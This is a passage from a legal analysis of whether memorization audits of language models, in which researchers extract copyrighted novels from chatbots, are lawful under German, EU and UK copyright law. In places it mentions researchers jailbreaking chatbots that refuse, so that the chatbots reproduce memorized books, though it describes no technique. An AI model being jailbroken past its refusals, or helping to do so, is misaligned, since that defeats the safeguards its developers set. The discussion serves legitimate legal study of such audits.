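At step 3 of the example, the team asks the chatbot to continue the novel and receives part of it. Under the Munich ruling, who made that copy depends on who controlled its making. The court held OpenAI responsible because it operated the models, chose the training data and was answerable for the models' design and for what they had memorized. Users had contributed only simple questions. But the court acknowledged that control can pass to users who "provoke" an output.

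A user does not provoke an output merely by wanting the text. GEMA's lawyers wanted only the lyrics, as evidence for a lawsuit. They also told the custom chatbots that the chatbots knew all song lyrics, and OpenAI argued that this and the repeated attempts amounted to provocation. The court still treated the prompts as simple, and its order covers GPT-4o, the model behind those chatbots. In the Suno case, the court also found the provider responsible for music that the model produced on "relatively simple prompts", according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*.

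The team's simplest method, asking the chatbot to continue the opening passage, is fairly close to what GEMA did. However, the team types in some of the novel itself, and a book can take hundreds of requests, while GEMA's lawyers needed only a handful of questions for each song. But each request only asks the chatbot to continue, and everything it adds comes from the model. A German court that followed the Munich ruling would probably say that the company made the copy.

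The answer is much less certain if the chatbot refuses and the team jailbreaks it, as Ahmed and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The company could say that the team deliberately defeated its precautions, which is a natural meaning of "provoke". The team could correctly reply that a jailbreak removes a refusal but cannot put a novel into a model. But that only shows that the company's training put the text in the weights, and the dispute at step 3 is over who caused this particular copy to appear. GEMA's lawyers used no jailbreak, so the court did not have to decide whether a jailbreak counts as provoking the output.

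Fine-tuning the model first, as Liu and colleagues did, would weaken the team's position further. The company would no longer have sole control over the model that produced the text, and a court might well find that the user had taken control of it. A team that wants to rely on the Munich ruling should therefore begin with plain requests and keep those results separate from anything obtained by jailbreaking or after fine-tuning.

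English courts have not decided who copies a work when a chatbot recites it, because Getty dropped its claim about outputs. The closest guidance comes from Getty's trade mark claim, which partly succeeded, although trade mark and copyright law have different tests for infringement. Stable Diffusion had sometimes generated images with a Getty watermark, and the judge found that these infringed Getty's trade marks in limited circumstances. She held Stability responsible, not the user who typed the prompt, because Stability had ultimate control over the training data, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. The Munich court gave a similar reason.

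A finding that the company is liable would not necessarily clear the research team. GEMA sued only OpenAI, so the court had no reason to decide whether a user could be liable for the same reply. The team can argue that the company made the copy, but relying on that argument alone would be unwise.

### What the team copies by saving the reply

At step 4 the team can no longer say that the company made every copy. GEMA attributed to OpenAI two kinds of copy made when ChatGPT answers: one in the working memory of the user's device, and a lasting one in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. But the team also saves the output to its own computer for the comparison, and the company neither makes nor controls that copy. If the chatbot reproduces nearly the whole book, the team will have a nearly complete copy of the novel in addition to its reference copy.

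British law is especially clear that copying includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means, even if the copy is transient or incidental to some other use. Even the copy in the memory of the team's computer while it displays the reply could therefore count. EU law also defines reproduction broadly enough that the Munich court had no doubt it covered language models.

Small mistakes do not stop an output from being a copy. The Munich order prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in whole or in part, including in altered form. A near-verbatim chapter of a novel is also a copy. A reply that only tells the same story in different words is not a copy of the text, though it may raise other copyright questions.

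The team therefore needs an exception or the owner's permission to save the output, regardless of who made the reply. If the company's reply infringed copyright, the owner might also argue that the team copied from an unlawful source. Some exceptions require lawful access, so a finding that the company infringed could weaken the team's position at this step, even though it helps at step 3.

If weights that have memorized a novel contain a copy of it, an auditor who downloads an open-weight model with those weights copies the novel too. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a German university would reproduce every book such a model had memorized just by installing it on its servers. In Britain, if the courts accept that memorization makes a model an infringing copy, a researcher could face a claim for importing it. That claim requires the importer to know or have reason to believe that the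 article infringes. A researcher who extracted the novel from a hosted version of the model before downloading the weights would find it hard to deny having reason to believe this.

### More reason to audit and more reason to resist

The Munich ruling makes memorization audits much more valuable to copyright owners. GEMA won with screenshots of ordinary chats compared side by side with the original lyrics, and it did not have to explain how the models stored them. In the Suno case, the court also heard academic research showing that people can extract training data from models, according to The Freelance. Getty's defeat also shows why audits matter, since the judge repeatedly noted that there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized Getty's pictures.

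When an outsider extracts training data from a model, the result can now be evidence that the model itself infringes copyright, as well as evidence about the training data. Under the Munich ruling, an AI company may have to stop using the model in its current form, disclose revenue and pay damages. The law firm CMS notes that the Suno judgment isn't final either, but two losses in the same court are enough to worry AI companies' lawyers.

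A company that wants to reduce this risk can buy licences or train a new model on data with fewer duplicates, as GEMA suggested to OpenAI. Blocking the prompts that elicit memorized works would probably be cheaper. That would not remove a copy from the weights, so the company might still be infringing under the Munich ruling, but copyright owners and auditors would find it harder to prove. Stability blocked Getty's prompts during the lawsuit, and the court never ruled on whether the images those prompts had produced infringed copyright.

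## Whether extraction is text and data mining under EU law

The research exception and the general TDM exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive permit copying only for text and data mining. The team in the example copies the novel at step 1 and saves the chatbot's output at step 4, and the novel's copyright owner could normally forbid both. If an audit doesn't count as mining, neither exception protects the team.

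EU courts do not appear to have decided whether extracting training data from a model counts as text and data mining. The debate so far has been about whether training does, and it has reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in *Like Company v Google*. Auditors can rely on some of the reasoning, although they use books very differently from AI developers.

### What counts as mining

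Article 2(2) of Directive 2019/790 defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information. This information includes, but is not limited to, patterns, trends and correlations.

An audit fits this definition best at step 4, the automated comparison of the output with the reference copy. Comparing the texts by hand would be analysis but not mining, so a team that wants to use the exceptions should leave the matching to software. Whether a person or a script types the prompts matters less, because prompting only collects the material.

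Both files are text in digital form. The team can digitize a paperback by scanning it, and the Munich court in GEMA's case against OpenAI accepted that the general TDM exception covers this kind of preparation.

The comparison also generates information, such as a recall figure of 3.5% or a finding that 821 consecutive words match the novel almost exactly. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court treated a rather similar comparison as mining. LAION, a German non-profit that builds datasets for AI training, had downloaded a photograph to check with software whether it matched its written description. The court reasoned that LAION was analysing the picture and the description for correlations.

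The directive's definition of mining sets no minimum amount, though an owner might object that one novel is too little because the preamble describes mining as processing large amounts of information. Courts have not read the definition narrowly. The Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale web scraping and indexing as mining, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. An index records little more than which pages contain which words, so a recall figure should also qualify as information.

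### The argument for covering the whole audit

The argument that the exceptions cover an audit's copies has four premises:

1. The team wants to know a fact about the model, namely whether its training data included the novel's text.
2. To establish that fact, software compares the model's output with the novel.
3. The software cannot do this unless the team has a digital copy of each text.
4. The exceptions permit copies that people make in order to carry out such an analysis.

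If all four are true, the exceptions permit the reference copy and the saved output, because the copied prose is used only to establish the fact.

The chatbot's output is the material the team analyzes, and the result is the figure its software computes from that output. The novel's owner could attack the first premise by arguing that the output is the novelist's own prose, which is expression and not information, but this confuses the material with the result. Every mining project on books starts with expression, which is why the directive needs a copyright exception for mining.

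However, the answer depends on what the team does. A recovered novel that a team member keeps to read for pleasure serves no analysis, and neither do novels that a hobbyist extracts only to collect. A team can protect itself by writing down beforehand what it wants to find out and how it will measure it, and by extracting no more than it needs. One long passage is enough to prove memorization, so a team that goes on to recover the rest of the book should have a reason, such as measuring how much of it the model can reproduce.

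A better objection concerns the fourth premise. The exceptions let people copy works in order to analyse them, but a person who prompts a chatbot for a novel causes somebody else's machine to produce a new copy for them to analyse, rather than copying a text already in front of them. An owner could argue that this creates the material to be mined and so comes before any mining.

The team could reply that a web crawler also causes another machine to send it a copy, and that crawling can undoubtedly be part of mining. But a publisher puts a web page on a server so that people can fetch it, whereas no one put the novel in the chatbot for users to retrieve. The Court of Justice also tends to read copyright exceptions strictly, though not so strictly as to defeat their purpose. A court could go either way on the copy that appears in the chatbot's reply. It would have much less reason to object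 to the team saving that reply, because the team would be storing existing text to analyse it.

Articles 3 and 4 do not cover putting a transcript online, however broadly "text and data mining" is read. They are exceptions to rights over copying, and publication also involves the separate right to make a work available to the public.

### Novel, output or model

It is unclear whether the team is mining the novel, the model's output or the model itself, and the answer affects which copies need a copyright exception.

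The novel is the simplest candidate for the text being analysed, because the software analyses a reference copy of it. The definition does not require the resulting information to be about that text, so it does not matter if, as the owner might argue, the audit reveals something only about a chatbot. A linguist who searches ten thousand novels to date a change in English grammar is doing ordinary text mining, even though the search reveals little about any one of the novels.

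The output is an equally good candidate, since it carries the evidence.

The model fits the definition more literally. Weights are data in digital form, and Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues used software to analyse open-weight models directly and calculate how likely they were to produce passages from 50 books. This method requires a copy of the weights. A team that tests a production model doesn't copy the weights, so it needs no copyright exception for them.

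The safest description of the hypothetical team's work is that the team mines two texts, the novel and the output, to learn about the model. This description covers every copy the team makes for the comparison, without implying that the team had the right to take the model itself apart.

### Computer programs and the right to study them

Articles 3 and 4 differ in who can use them, and also in which rights they limit:

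| Act that normally needs permission | Research exception (Article 3) | General TDM exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a work such as a novel | Covered | Covered |
| Taking the contents of a protected database | Covered | Covered |
| Copying a press publication | Covered | Covered |
| Copying or adapting a computer program | Not covered | Covered |
| Making a work available to the public | Not covered | Not covered |

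Both articles permit "extractions" as well as reproductions. In EU database law, "extraction" means transferring a database's contents to another medium, not getting memorized text out of a model, so the team cannot rely on the articles' use of the same word.

Article 3 omits computer programs, which seems odd because it leaves universities worse off in this respect than commercial miners. The omission doesn't affect the imaginary team, which only prompts a chatbot and never copies the company's software. A university that downloads an open-weight model usually gets some code along with the weights. Most open-weight licences permit copying that code, but if one didn't, the university would have to rely on Article 4, under which the rightholder can opt out.

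The EU's Software Directive (Directive 2009/24) may also protect auditors. Article 5(3) allows someone with the right to use a copy of a program to observe, study or test how it functions to work out the ideas and principles behind it, but only while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to do. Article 8 voids contract terms that take this right away.

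The leading case is *SAS Institute v World Programming*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2012. SAS sold statistical software. World Programming bought copies of the learning edition, studied how they ran, and wrote a rival product that could run programs written for SAS. There was no sign that it had seen or copied SAS's source code. The Court held that copyright in a program does not protect what the program does, the programming language or the format of its data files. It also held that a licensee may study a program by doing what the licence already permits, and that the owner cannot use the licence to prevent this, even if the licensee's purpose falls outside the licence.

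World Programming's method resembles a memorization audit. It too supplied inputs, watched the outputs and drew conclusions about something it could not open. The similarity is tempting, but four things stand in the way of an auditor who relies on Article 5(3):

- The right belongs to a person entitled to use "a copy" of a program. World Programming had discs. A chatbot customer has an account, and the program runs on the company's servers. A court might treat remote use as equivalent, but it would have to stretch the words.
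- A model's weights may not be a computer program at all. EU law protects a program if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and nobody writes the weights. Automated training produces them, and separate software then uses them to generate text.
- An auditor wants to know which books a company trained on. This is hard to describe as an idea or principle underlying the program. How the model selects its next token would fit those words much better.
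- Even if Article 5(3) applies, it limits only the rights of the program's owner. It gives no defence against the novelist or the publisher.

Article 5(3) is therefore of little use for copying the novel. If it helps at all, it helps in a dispute with the AI company over the account's terms, where an auditor of a downloaded model is in a stronger position than the imaginary team.

### *Like Company v Google*

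Like Company runs Hungarian web portals that carry free news articles and earn money from advertising. It complains that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and later Gemini, used its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the company does not claim copyright in the articles. It relies only on the press publishers' right, an EU right over the online use of news publications by internet services.

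Its main example is a July 2023 article on one of its sites, which reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarize the article, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide and critics who worried about the environment, neither of which was in the article.

A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court's hearing lasted six hours, according to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026). On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion as Advocate General, a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate.

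Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training a model. Commentators had already raised the first problem. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) called the connection between the training question and the facts "spurious at best", and the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, described the reference as factually murky in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling*.

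A memorization audit could have supplied the missing evidence. Gemini's summary was not evidence of training, because the chatbot can look up articles on the web and most of the details in the summary were invented. If the model had continued several of the articles word for word with web access switched off, Like Company could have shown that their text was in the training data. It would still have lost on the other ground, because the publishers' right would not have covered the training, though a novelist relying on ordinary copyright would not have that problem.

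*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) also discusses training, for the sake of completeness. Szpunar's general view is that developers copy works when they train a model, but that the TDM exception in Article 4 normally permits this. He warns that his views on these hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

He attaches two conditions, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical protections, and they must respect opt-outs, including those in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a website they may visit. He points rightholders who want to check whether a developer has respected an opt-out to the training summaries that the AI Act requires. The summaries need not name individual works, so they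 are not much help to a novelist.

The opinion is less useful on whether a trained model is itself a copy. Szpunar discusses the trained model separately from the copies developers make before and during training, in the part where he argues that training involves acts of reproduction. The Court's press release does not mention the point, and the directive offers little guidance. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Memorisation in generative models and EU copyright law* (2024) finds an implicit assumption in the directive's preamble that developers make their copies while preparing the data and that none remain in the model. The Munich ruling against OpenAI is still the clearest authority for auditors who want to download a model that has memorized a novel, and it is unfavourable to them.

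Most of the opinion concerns the chatbot's answers. Gemini often finds current web pages and bases its reply on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar thinks this can infringe the publishers' right either when the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or when the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Like Company's own example, a summary whose most striking details were invented, probably fails this test, as Rijo notes.

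An answer that continues a novel for several thousand words would clearly meet the test of recognizable expression. However, Szpunar was writing about articles that a chatbot fetches from the web, not text that a model has memorized, so a court would have to extend his reasoning to step 3. If it did, his reasoning about responsibility would also matter. He would hold the provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. A company whose chatbot continues a novel on request has few such measures to point to. It would have a better defence if the chatbot had refused until the team jailbroke it, as it would under the Munich ruling.

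The opinion does not bind the judges, but they usually follow the Advocate General, according to AFP's *IA* (2026), which expected a judgment about six months later. No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. The Court may not address mining, because it has no need to interpret Article 4 if it accepts that the training questions are inadmissible. Szpunar's remarks on training would then remain only an influential opinion.

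### The three-step test

Even a use that fits the definition of mining must pass the three-step test, a limit on copyright exceptions that comes from international treaties. EU law applies this test to both mining exceptions. Under the test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests.

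Szpunar applied each step of the test to training and concluded that the test gave no reason to read the TDM exception more narrowly. The opposite conclusion was arguable. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. An exception that lets developers train for free therefore looks like a conflict with normal exploitation. But Szpunar also observes that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs and that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such. Schrepel, who studies competition law, counts 34 points in the opinion that rest on premises about markets and finds no source cited for 18 of them. Schrepel doesn't say that these premises are wrong, and several are standard, but the Court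 might weigh the economics differently.

An audit should pass more easily than training does. Copying one novel to test one model is a narrow use. Copyright owners sell novels to readers and increasingly license them to AI developers, but no comparable market exists for permission to check whether a developer used a book. The team's copies cannot take sales from the novel while they stay on a university server.

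If the team posted a near-complete extracted novel online as research data, the copyright owner would have a good argument that the audit conflicts with normal exploitation of the novel. So restricting access to the team's files helps its legal position somewhat, besides being good practice.

### If training is not mining

Some scholars argue that training AI models is not text and data mining (TDM). The law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober made the fullest case that the EU's TDM rules do not cover generative training, in a 2024 study for Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and artists' associations. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), *Like Company* was a chance for the Court to clarify how those rules apply to AI.

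Dornis and Stober argue that mining takes semantic information from works, such as facts and trends, and leaves the expression behind. Generative training also takes what they call syntactic information, or how the author put the words together, because a model has to learn this to write. They add that legislators in 2019 did not have generative AI in mind and that its outputs can compete with the works it learned from, which they think is incompatible with the three-step test.

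This argument has some force, because a developer does want the model to absorb how people write, not merely to report on it. But the definition covers any automated analysis that generates information and doesn't distinguish between kinds of information. Szpunar, the Munich court and the EU's legislators have also all leaned, to some degree, towards treating training as text and data mining. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 never applied to training.

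Even if the Court agreed with Dornis and Stober, a memorization audit could still be mining, because the team only computes a figure and does not build anything that writes novels. The objection that a developer exploits the author's expression does not obviously apply to the audit, since the figure does not compete with the novel or imitate it.

However, if mining covered only semantic information, as a strict version of their distinction implies, it would exclude audits, which analyse the syntactic side of a text by comparing exact words in their exact order. It would also exclude plagiarism detection software and the statistical study of an author's style, which has relied on counting words since long before language models. The Munich court even included syntactic rules among the information that miners may look for. A more sensible test is whether someone uses the expression in the result,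 which an auditor does not do.

Conversely, a ruling by the Court that training is mining would not establish that extraction is too, because the disputed copy at step 3 comes from a finished model, and the Munich court would not extend the exception to lyrics in such a model. The team's own files are easier to defend, but the defence gets weaker if the team keeps them for no research purpose long after finishing the analysis.

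### Verdicts for the five steps

These verdicts assume that the team meets the directive's conditions on who may mine and on lawful access.

The reference copy at step 1 is very probably covered, because the team copies the novel so that software can analyse it, which is the clearest case the directive covers. The three-step test gives no reason to doubt this as long as the team keeps the copy secure.

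The opening passage at step 2 is probably covered too, because the team sends it as part of the same procedure. The team does need a legal basis for sending it, even if it is short. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about a Danish media-monitoring service, the Court of Justice held that an eleven-word snippet can be a partial reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The first sentence of a novel often does, though few owners would sue over it.

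Step 3 is uncertain. If a court decides that the company made the copy in the chatbot's reply, as the Munich ruling suggests for simple prompts, the team needs no exception for that copy. If the court decides that the team made it, the team can reasonably argue that it did so to carry out mining, but no ruling supports that argument. A jailbreak makes it less certain who made the copy, but the argument about purpose would stay the same because the work would still be analysis.

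The saved output at step 4 is probably covered, because the team stores it for an automated comparison that generates information, which is nearly all the definition of text and data mining requires. The owner could still object that the team obtained the text by having a machine produce it, and there could be a dispute over whether the team had lawful access to an infringing reply. The comparison needs no permission apart from that needed for the copies it requires.

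At step 5, copyright in the novel does not stop the team from publishing its figures, but the mining exceptions do not let it publish the transcripts. EU law also allows member states to permit quotation for purposes such as criticism or review. Short extracts that illustrate a finding have a fair chance of qualifying, provided that the team names the source and quotes no more than it needs. Whole chapters are unlikely to qualify. Germany also lets non-commercial researchers share their mining copies with a defined group of collaborators and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research, until that work is finished. A German team could therefore show full transcripts to a reviewer but not post them publicly.

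## Which researchers the EU exceptions cover and what lawful access means

The research exception in Article 3 depends on who makes the copies and why, so the same chatbot audit might be lawful for a university but not for a newspaper. Anyone Article 3 leaves out must rely on Article 4, which lets rightsholders opt out. Both articles also require lawful access to the work, a condition that is awkward to apply to a memorization audit because some of the text the team analyses is chatbot output.

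### Research organisations and everyone else

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research. Under Article 2(1), a research organisation is a university, a research institute or another body whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that also involves research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Cultural heritage institutions are publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio heritage institutions.

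| Auditor | Exception for copying the novel | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| University team | Article 3 | The project must be scientific research |
| Public library or archive | Article 3 | The same |
| Non-profit institute | Article 3 | Research must be its primary goal |
| Independent researcher | Article 4, or a wider national rule | Depends on the country |
| Journalist | Article 4 | The owner may have opted out |
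| Commercial audit firm | Article 4 | The owner may have opted out |
| Publisher's own investigator | None needed for the publisher's own books | Needs Article 4 for anyone else's |

Germany's version of Article 3, section 60d of its Copyright Act, also covers individual researchers with non-commercial purposes. In a country that follows the directive's wording closely, an independent researcher would have to rely on Article 4.

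An investigator working for the novel's owner already has permission to copy it. But a sound audit also needs a second book as a negative control, and that book may belong to a rival publisher.

A publisher that opts out to keep AI companies from training on its books may also prevent a journalist from using Article 4 to check whether the companies complied. The journalist can ask the publisher for permission, and the publisher may well agree if it is also suspicious of AI companies. That is practical for one novel, but asking the rights holders for a thousand novels would take a lot of work.

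### *Kneschke v LAION*

In the leading case on both exceptions, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that builds datasets for AI training, over its 2021 download of a preview of one of his pictures from a photo agency's website. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, LAION took a list of image addresses and descriptions from an existing dataset, downloaded the images, and used software to discard those that didn't match their descriptions. The resulting dataset has 5.85 billion entries, which contain links and descriptions but no pictures.

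On 27 September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION, holding that the research exception covered the download. On 10 December 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court agreed and held that the general exception also covered it.

The appeal court accepted that building the dataset was a methodical, verifiable process aimed at future knowledge, and classed it as applied research. The work still counted as research even though companies could use the dataset to build commercial models, because LAION gave its results to everyone. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* describes the exception LAION relied on as broad and unrestricted.

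This reasoning suits a university audit, because the team follows a procedure that others can check and wants to learn something about the model. If a novelist later cites the published figures in a lawsuit, that should matter no more than the commercial use of LAION's dataset did. The rulings are also useful because they decided little about AI training. Pesch (2025) points out in *The case of LAION* that the 2024 judgment concerned only the preparation of datasets. That preparation is closer to an auditor's comparison than training is.

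But the rulings may be overturned. The appeal court allowed a further appeal, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the photographer's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one description wasn't data mining, because mining requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

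The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the court would have to refer any open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. Unternehmen-Heute's report left open whether it would. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as poised to refer the case. The decision is due on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). A referral could cover opt-outs, the research exception and the definition of mining, and auditors would probably wait years for the answers.

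### Funded teams and experts for claimants

Suppose a publisher pays for the university team's audit. The directive excludes an organisation if a company has decisive influence over it, for example as a controlling shareholder or member (the preamble's example), and could get preferential access to its results. A grant does not ordinarily give a publisher control of a university, so the team would still qualify, probably even if the publisher saw the results a few weeks early. The preamble also provides for research organisations working with private partners and using their tools.

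The same test applies to funding from an AI company. A university department can take a grant from a chatbot developer and still be part of a research organisation, but an institute does not qualify if the developer appoints its board and sees its findings first. Some members of the association LAION also had jobs at AI companies, but the Hamburg Regional Court held in 2024 that this did not make the association's own work commercial.

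A non-profit that works for claimants in copyright suits isn't a research organisation if its primary goal is to support litigation, however careful its methods are. A genuine research institute that accepts a commission from claimants does qualify, but its copies must still serve scientific research. A confidential report that the claimants' lawyers may withhold if they dislike the result looks more like evidence-gathering. The institute would be in a much better position if it fixed its method in advance and kept the right to publish whatever it found. If the claimants own the copyright in the novel, their permission covers the copying.

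### What counts as an opt-out

University teams relying on Article 3 can disregard opt-outs, but anyone relying on Article 4 has to check for them. The courts have not settled what form an opt-out must take.

Under Article 4(3), a rightholder must reserve the use expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content that is publicly available online. In Kneschke's case, the photo agency's terms and the website's source code used ordinary English prose to prohibit downloading by "automated programs", according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The regional court suggested, without having to decide, that such a ban might well be machine-readable. The appeal court disagreed. It required that software be able to interpret the reservation automatically, not merely capture its text, as Morgan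 Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026) explains, and it found that Kneschke had not shown that software could do so in the second half of 2021.

The date of a download matters a great deal because language models can now identify what a website's terms prohibit. In *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar would accept a reservation in a site's terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, according to KIberblick. That is close to the Hamburg appeal court's test, but it may well lead to the opposite result for a download made today. An audit firm would be unwise to ignore a plain-language opt-out just because LAION did so successfully.

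The machine-readability dispute hardly matters for printed books. The requirement concerns works online, and the preamble lets rightsholders reserve their rights in other cases by unilateral declaration. Since 2024, Penguin Random House has been adding a notice to its books' copyright pages that cites Article 4(3) and reserves the books from the TDM exception. A journalist who scans one of these books cannot object that the printed notice isn't machine-readable.

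A narrower opt-out might leave room for an audit. Szpunar also accepts Google-Extended, a setting that lets a website refuse the use of its content for Google's AI models. Because a reservation has to be express, an auditor could argue that one directed only at AI training does not forbid other kinds of mining. Opt-outs can also appear where an auditor would not think to look. LG München I (2026) noted in the Suno case that GEMA had declared one in the legal notice of its own website.

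The AI company can reserve rights in its own software, but it cannot opt out on the novelist's behalf because it has no rights in the novel.

### Lawful access to the reference copy

Article 3 applies to works to which the researchers "have lawful access", and Article 4 to "lawfully accessible" works. Neither article defines lawful access. Recital 14, part of the directive's preamble, describes it as access under an open access policy, through a contract such as a subscription, or "through other lawful means", and includes content freely available online. If a university subscribes to a service, its staff and students have lawful access on the terms of that subscription. Recitals do not bind courts as the articles do, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

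The team clearly has lawful access to a paperback it has bought or has borrowed from a library. It also has lawful access to an e-book the university has licensed, although a technical lock may prevent copying.

Ahmed and colleagues used Books3, a pirated collection, for their audit in the United States, but a European team that did so would be taking a serious risk. Szpunar thinks developers who rely on Article 4 may not take works from obviously illegal sources, and nothing in the wording of Article 3 suggests a softer rule for universities. In *ACI Adam*, a 2014 case from the Netherlands, the Court of Justice refused to apply the private copying exception to copies from unlawful sources, even though the text of the exception did not mention the source.

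A team that owns the paperback but downloads a pirated file to avoid scanning the book has a somewhat better argument, because Article 3 requires lawful access to the work, not to a particular copy. A court might accept this, but *ACI Adam* weighs against it, and scanning a book takes only an afternoon. Buying the books, as Liu and colleagues did, is safer.

The legal scholar Kacper Szkalej argued in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?* (2025) that the lawful access condition can defeat the research exception. The exception is supposed to let researchers mine without asking permission, but they still have to ask for access, typically by taking out a subscription. The owner can use the price, the contract and the technical design of the service to control what they do. The directive makes contract terms that conflict with Article 3 unenforceable, but that does not help researchers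 if the owner refuses them access.

The argument has little force for a single novel, because anyone can buy a paperback without giving a reason. It is much more serious for an audit of ten thousand books or of a paywalled newspaper archive. It also applies fairly well to the AI side of the audit, since the company under investigation controls the team's account and can raise the price or limit the number of requests.

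### Lawful access through the model

The chatbot's reply is a second copy of the novel's text, and the team needs lawful access to that copy too to save it under either exception.

If the team pays for its account or programming interface and has kept to the company's terms, it has lawful access to the chatbot. It does not necessarily have lawful access to the novel through the chatbot, because the contracts that recital 14 mentions are with rightholders, and the AI company has no rights in the novel to pass on.

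If lawful access attaches to the work, the team's paperback gives it that access before it sends the first prompt, and the model's reply only repeats text the team already has. This argument is stronger for the output than for Books3, because the team can always use a lawful reference copy instead of Books3, but it can't learn what a model outputs without looking at the output.

The owner would cite *ACI Adam* and argue that the team is copying from an unlawful source, because on the Munich court's reasoning the model contains an infringing copy and the company infringes again by supplying the text. But the Court of Justice was worried in *ACI Adam* that an exception for such copies would encourage piracy and reduce sales, and a transcript on a locked university server does neither.

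The owner's reading would also make the exceptions nearly useless for memorization audits, and courts are supposed to interpret exceptions so that they remain effective. If access were lawful only when the reply did not infringe, the exceptions would protect audits that find nothing but not those that find the novel, and the team could not know which kind it was running until it had finished. The owner might respond that the EU's legislators wrote the exceptions for mining in general and never promised that they would work for investigating infringement, which is true but doesn't mean the legislators excluded that use.

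No court appears to have ruled on the point. A university that sends plain prompts to an ordinary commercial chatbot probably has lawful access at present. A chatbot is not an obviously illegal source in the way a pirate library is, and the Munich ruling is not final and concerned only song lyrics. The team's position would be weaker if a final judgment had found the same novel in the same model, though the team could still make the paperback argument.

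Working with open weights is legally riskier. A developer that publishes a model permits everyone to download its weights, and under recital 14, freely available content counts as lawfully accessible. But the developer cannot license the novels that the model has memorized, and a research team that has a paperback of one of them has lawful access only to that novel.

For the others, the team would have to argue that a well-known company's model is not an obviously illegal source. That argument gets harder to make as researchers show which books particular models have memorized. A team that only needs text from an open-weight model can avoid making this copy by using a version that someone else hosts.

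### Keeping the copies and showing them to others

Article 3(2) requires researchers to store their copies "with an appropriate level of security" and lets them keep the copies for scientific research, including the verification of results, with no set time limit. Article 4 lets people keep copies only for as long as mining requires. A newspaper that has finished its analysis and published the story may therefore have to delete its copies, unless it has more mining to do, even though it could need them as evidence if the company's lawyers write a year later.

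The right to keep copies is especially valuable in an audit because, once a company withdraws a model, the saved transcripts are the only evidence of what the model produced. However, Article 3(2) covers only copies made in compliance with Article 3. If a court decided that the team had no lawful access to the text in the chatbot's reply, the team would also lose the right to keep it.

Appropriate security for a single novel presumably means something like an encrypted disk or a university server with few users. Recital 15 allows member states to make more specific arrangements, such as appointing trusted bodies to store the copies, as long as the arrangements are proportionate.

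Article 3 covers copying a transcript to keep for verification, but not sending it to the person who wants to verify it. Recital 15 leaves peer review and joint research to an older, optional exception in the EU's 2001 copyright directive, so what a team may send to a colleague at another university depends on national law. A team outside Germany may have no equivalent of the German rule on sharing with collaborators and reviewers.

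The team can still let others check its work without sending anyone the novel. It can invite a reviewer to inspect the transcripts on its premises, or run the reviewer's software on them and send back the figures. It can also publish which edition it used and where every matching passage appears, so that anyone with the same edition can see which pages the model reproduced. A reader who suspects that the team invented the transcripts would need to see them, but the research exception gives the reader no right to demand them.

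## Japan's exception for uses that are not for enjoyment

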